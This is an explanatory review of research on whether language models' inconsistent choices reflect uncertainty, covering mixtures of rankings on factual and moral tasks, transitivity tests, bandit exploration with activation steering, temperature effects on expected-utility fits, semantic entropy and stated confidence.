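On the factual tasks, the rankings look like competing beliefs about the world. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of the 50 cities by population places Denver 41st, but two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third. Denver has only one population, so the disagreement reflects neither uncertainty about values nor several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. If the confusion comes from ignorance, putting the population figures in the prompt should make the rankings merge.

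The Moral Machine results could reflect several sets of values. In the human data, a ranking that protects children and pregnant women has a weight of 59%, and one that protects doctors and executives has 26%. But those data come from many people, and the mixture would look the same if each of them were completely sure of their values. A language model trained on text by many authors might similarly have learned to answer as different people would, without being in doubt about anything.

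The third possibility is that the rankings only summarise a set of probabilities. Qwen 2.5 14B answers without reasoning first, but its half-life choices have an effective number of 4.48. For a given prompt, hardly anything random happens before the sampler draws the label, so the program can't have drawn a ranking and then applied it. Chawla and colleagues say that the model behaves *as if* it had several rankings, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

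A model that reasons first could work this way, with an early random token leading it into one line of argument. But the fitted mixture depends only on how often each item beat each other item, and every comparison was a separate request. Asking for several related choices in one conversation would be more informative, because the choices should follow a single ranking if the model adopts one at the start and mix rankings if it doesn't. Even a model that sticks to one ranking might be expressing one of several sets of values, or acting on one of several hypotheses about which values are right. Telling these possibilities apart would require evidence about which ranking is right, which is rarely available for moral questions.

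### Moral choices with the sampler removed

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the probabilities of the first token instead of sampling answers. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of one-sentence stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which was worse. The models answered "1" or "2" with reasoning switched off. The seven principles, which included fairness, loyalty and physical care, formed 21 pairs. Six sets of stories of different severity, each in two orders, gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

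The choices in each set were tested against three standards. The weak utility model requires the more probable choice in every pair to follow one ranking. The high certainty model also requires each of those choices to have a probability of at least 90%. The general random utility model requires that some mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities. For three options, this means that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) must lie between 0 and 1.

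These standards and strong stochastic transitivity can disagree:

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Majority choices follow one ranking | Strong stochastic transitivity | Some mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.00, 0.58, 0.66 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | No | No | Yes |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 | Yes | No | No |

The row with 0.58 and 0.66 describes the diner with one new restaurant. Wasson and colleagues use the last two rows to show that a set of choices can follow one ranking without fitting a mixture, or fit a mixture without following one ranking.

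Of the 60 sets, 36 followed one ranking, 8 did so with high certainty, and 13 fitted a mixture. If each of the 21 choices in a set were a coin toss, only about one set in 400 would follow a ranking, so the models' moral choices do have some order. That order is fragile, since swapping the two stories in each pair changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical care from the worst thing to violate to the second least bad.

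The models' scores for the same pair of stories depended on which story came first. This inconsistency did not come from random sampling, because nothing was sampled. If sampling noise were the only cause of the models' inconsistent choices, their scores would have been consistent, so at least part of the inconsistency arises before sampling.

The low figure for mixtures seems to conflict with the results of Chawla and colleagues, whose mixtures predicted choices well. The models and tasks were different, and so was the question, since a mixture can be the best available predictor without fitting exactly. An exact fit is especially hard when choices are nearly certain. Choices with probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99 almost always follow one ranking, but the probabilities give a sum of 1.008, so no mixture fits them. GPT-5.2 met the high certainty standard in six sets and the mixture standard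 in only five.

Pooling may explain more of the difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models both followed a single ranking and fitted a mixture, including Gemini, none of whose separate sets had fitted one. Averaging moves probabilities towards one half, where the requirement is easy to meet. For instance, no mixture fits probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 for the three pairs, or of 0, 0 and 0.5, but their average is 0.5 for every pair, which a mixture does fit.

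Chawla and colleagues repeated their transitivity test with the prompt and order held fixed, but they appear to have fitted the mixtures to answers pooled over all eight conditions. Some of their rankings may therefore reflect the version of the prompt or an option's position in it. Fitting the mixtures separately for each condition would show how many of the rankings remain.

### Exploring too little

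Inconsistent choices can be useful when a model can learn from the results. In problems where Thompson sampling does well, a good agent varies its choices at first and becomes more consistent as it gathers evidence. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, studied whether a language model does this. Mixtral-8x7B repeatedly chose between two buttons, each of which gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 10. The model wrote a short thought before each choice and saw the reward afterwards.

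In one version, the buttons gave 99 and 101 points on average. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 presses of each, which reduces the standard error of the difference to 1 point, half the true gap. Mixtral usually settled on one button after a few presses, often the worse one. It also settled on one after a few presses when both averaged 100. A Thompson sampler that had pressed each button five times and received averages 2 points apart would still press the lower one 38% of the time.

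Rahn and colleagues call this overconfidence. The choices alone don't establish overconfidence, because the averager from the first section would also keep pressing whichever button had the higher average, however uncertain its estimates were. Either way, Mixtral's steady choices don't show that it had enough evidence. Their measure also combines all variation in choices, so it can't separate directed from random exploration. An experiment like the Horizon Task could separate them if it held the past rewards in the prompt fixed and changed only the number of remaining choices.

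Rahn and colleagues also traced where in its text Mixtral made its decision. After each token of Mixtral's thought, they generated 20 continuations and counted how many ended with it choosing the first button. In one run, individual words shifted the odds at the fourth choice, but by the 17th, nothing in the thought affected the choice. The same method could show whether a model that seems to have several rankings adopts one of them partway through its reasoning.

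### Temperature and steering

Mixtral tended to settle early instead of exploring, and raising the temperature barely changed this until the text became too garbled for the program to extract a choice from it.

The softmax formula suggests why raising the temperature makes the text incoherent long before it changes the decision. Suppose the two buttons' tokens differ by 10 logits when the model names its choice. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the chance of the less likely button from 0.005% to only 0.7%. In the earlier case of 50,000 unsuitable tokens, the same change raises the chance of picking one of them from 5% to 98%, if a single suitable token has the rest of the probability.

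Rahn and colleagues then altered the network's internal activity instead. They recorded its activations (the numbers a layer computes) just before each decision, and estimated the entropy of the choice from 25 samples. They then averaged the activations, giving more weight to those that preceded high-entropy choices, to get a "steering vector". Adding this vector while the model generated text raised the entropy of its choices well beyond what temperature could achieve, and its written thoughts expressed more doubt. A vector from one task also worked on an equivalent task described as a different scenario.

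They conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its actions. The change in the written thoughts supports this, since simple action noise wouldn't make a model write that it needs more information. But entropy was high early in each run and low later, so the vector may partly represent being at the start of a task. Steering also gives the model no new reason for doubt, because the evidence in the prompt stays the same and the variation depends on how much of the vector the experimenter adds.

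Temperature seems to affect some choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between insurance claims to investigate and between gambles, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. He fitted a softmax in which a number α multiplies each option's expected utility, so choices follow expected utility more closely when α is higher. When GPT-4o chose between gambles, α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For that model, the probability of a downward trend was 98% with the gambles and 99% with the insurance claims.

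Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend on either task, but this is only weak evidence that temperature had no effect. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect a fall in α only if it was about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it could easily have missed a fall of about 25, the size of GPT-4o's.

Mixtral and GPT-4o may have behaved differently because of the size of the gap between their options' scores. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of choosing the lower-scoring of two options from 27% to 34% if the scores differ by 1, but only from 0.005% to 0.13% if they differ by 10. Choices between similar insurance claims may involve many small gaps, while a model that has settled on a button has a large one.

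GPT-4o's α also shows that the sampler was not the only source of departures from expected utility. If it had been, α would have been infinite at temperature 0 and would have fallen to a fifth of its value between temperatures 0.3 and 1.5. Instead, it fell by about half, from 107 to 52. The remaining departures may come from the assessments the model wrote before choosing, or from its use of a decision rule other than expected utility. Helzner notes that temperature affected the assessments as well as the choices.

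### Wording and content

When a model answers in sentences, its token probabilities combine doubt about what to say with freedom in how to say it. Take the earlier model that spread its 60% chance of a correct answer over ten phrasings and put the other 40% on a single wrong one. Compare it with a model that always gives the correct answer, in ten equally likely phrasings:

| Model | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
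|---|---|---|
| Correct 60% of the time | 2.05 | 0.67 |
| Always correct | 2.30 | 0 |

By wording alone, the model that never changes its answer looks like the less certain one.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the entropy over the meanings of a language model's answers. A program samples several answers to the same question. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, and the program groups those that do. It then adds up the probability in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals.

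Semantic entropy removes only the variation in wording. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. When the answer is a choice, each option is its own group. The noisy sampler and the hypothesis sampler both choose A 73% of the time, so both have a semantic entropy of 0.58, though only the hypothesis sampler is uncertain about the values. The averager is also uncertain about them, but its semantic entropy is zero. In experiments with single-letter answers, the wording doesn't vary, so semantic entropy would add nothing to the choice frequencies.

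### Asking the model how sure it is

One could also ask a model how confident it is in A and compare its answer with how often it chooses A. If the answers were accurate, this would distinguish the noisy sampler, the hypothesis sampler and the averager, because any two of them differ in their confidence in A, in how often they choose it, or both.

But a model's stated confidence is also generated text, and training shapes it like any other text. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reviews research with mixed findings. Models can often predict whether they can answer a question correctly, but they tend not to express uncertainty, and their numerical probabilities are poorly calibrated. Some researchers argue that reading the token probabilities is more faithful than asking the model.

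Huang and colleagues tested whether models state the same probabilities when given the same prompt repeatedly. They asked nine open-weight models for the probability that a traveller of a certain age and education would fly to each of 300 US airports, mostly at a temperature of 0.2 and up to 20 times per prompt. The most probable destinations stabilised after a few repetitions, while the unlikely ones kept changing. For flights from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B named 19 destinations in one answer and 32 across 20 answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the counts were 29 and 100.

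Results differed much more between models. Any two of the three sizes of Llama had the same five top destinations in less than 13% of cases, and changing the model altered the probabilities more than changing the traveller or the season did. Since the models' differing probabilities can't all be right, a model can produce nearly the same probabilities every time even when they are wrong.

These probabilities also describe chance variation among travellers, and a model could be certain of them. An estimate that 70% of travellers would choose Atlanta doesn't show how confident the model is in that figure, or how often it would choose Atlanta itself. Researchers studying the model's own values would have to ask for all three numbers separately. They would also need to provide evidence that bears on the answer, to see whether the model's stated confidence rises when it has more reason to be sure.
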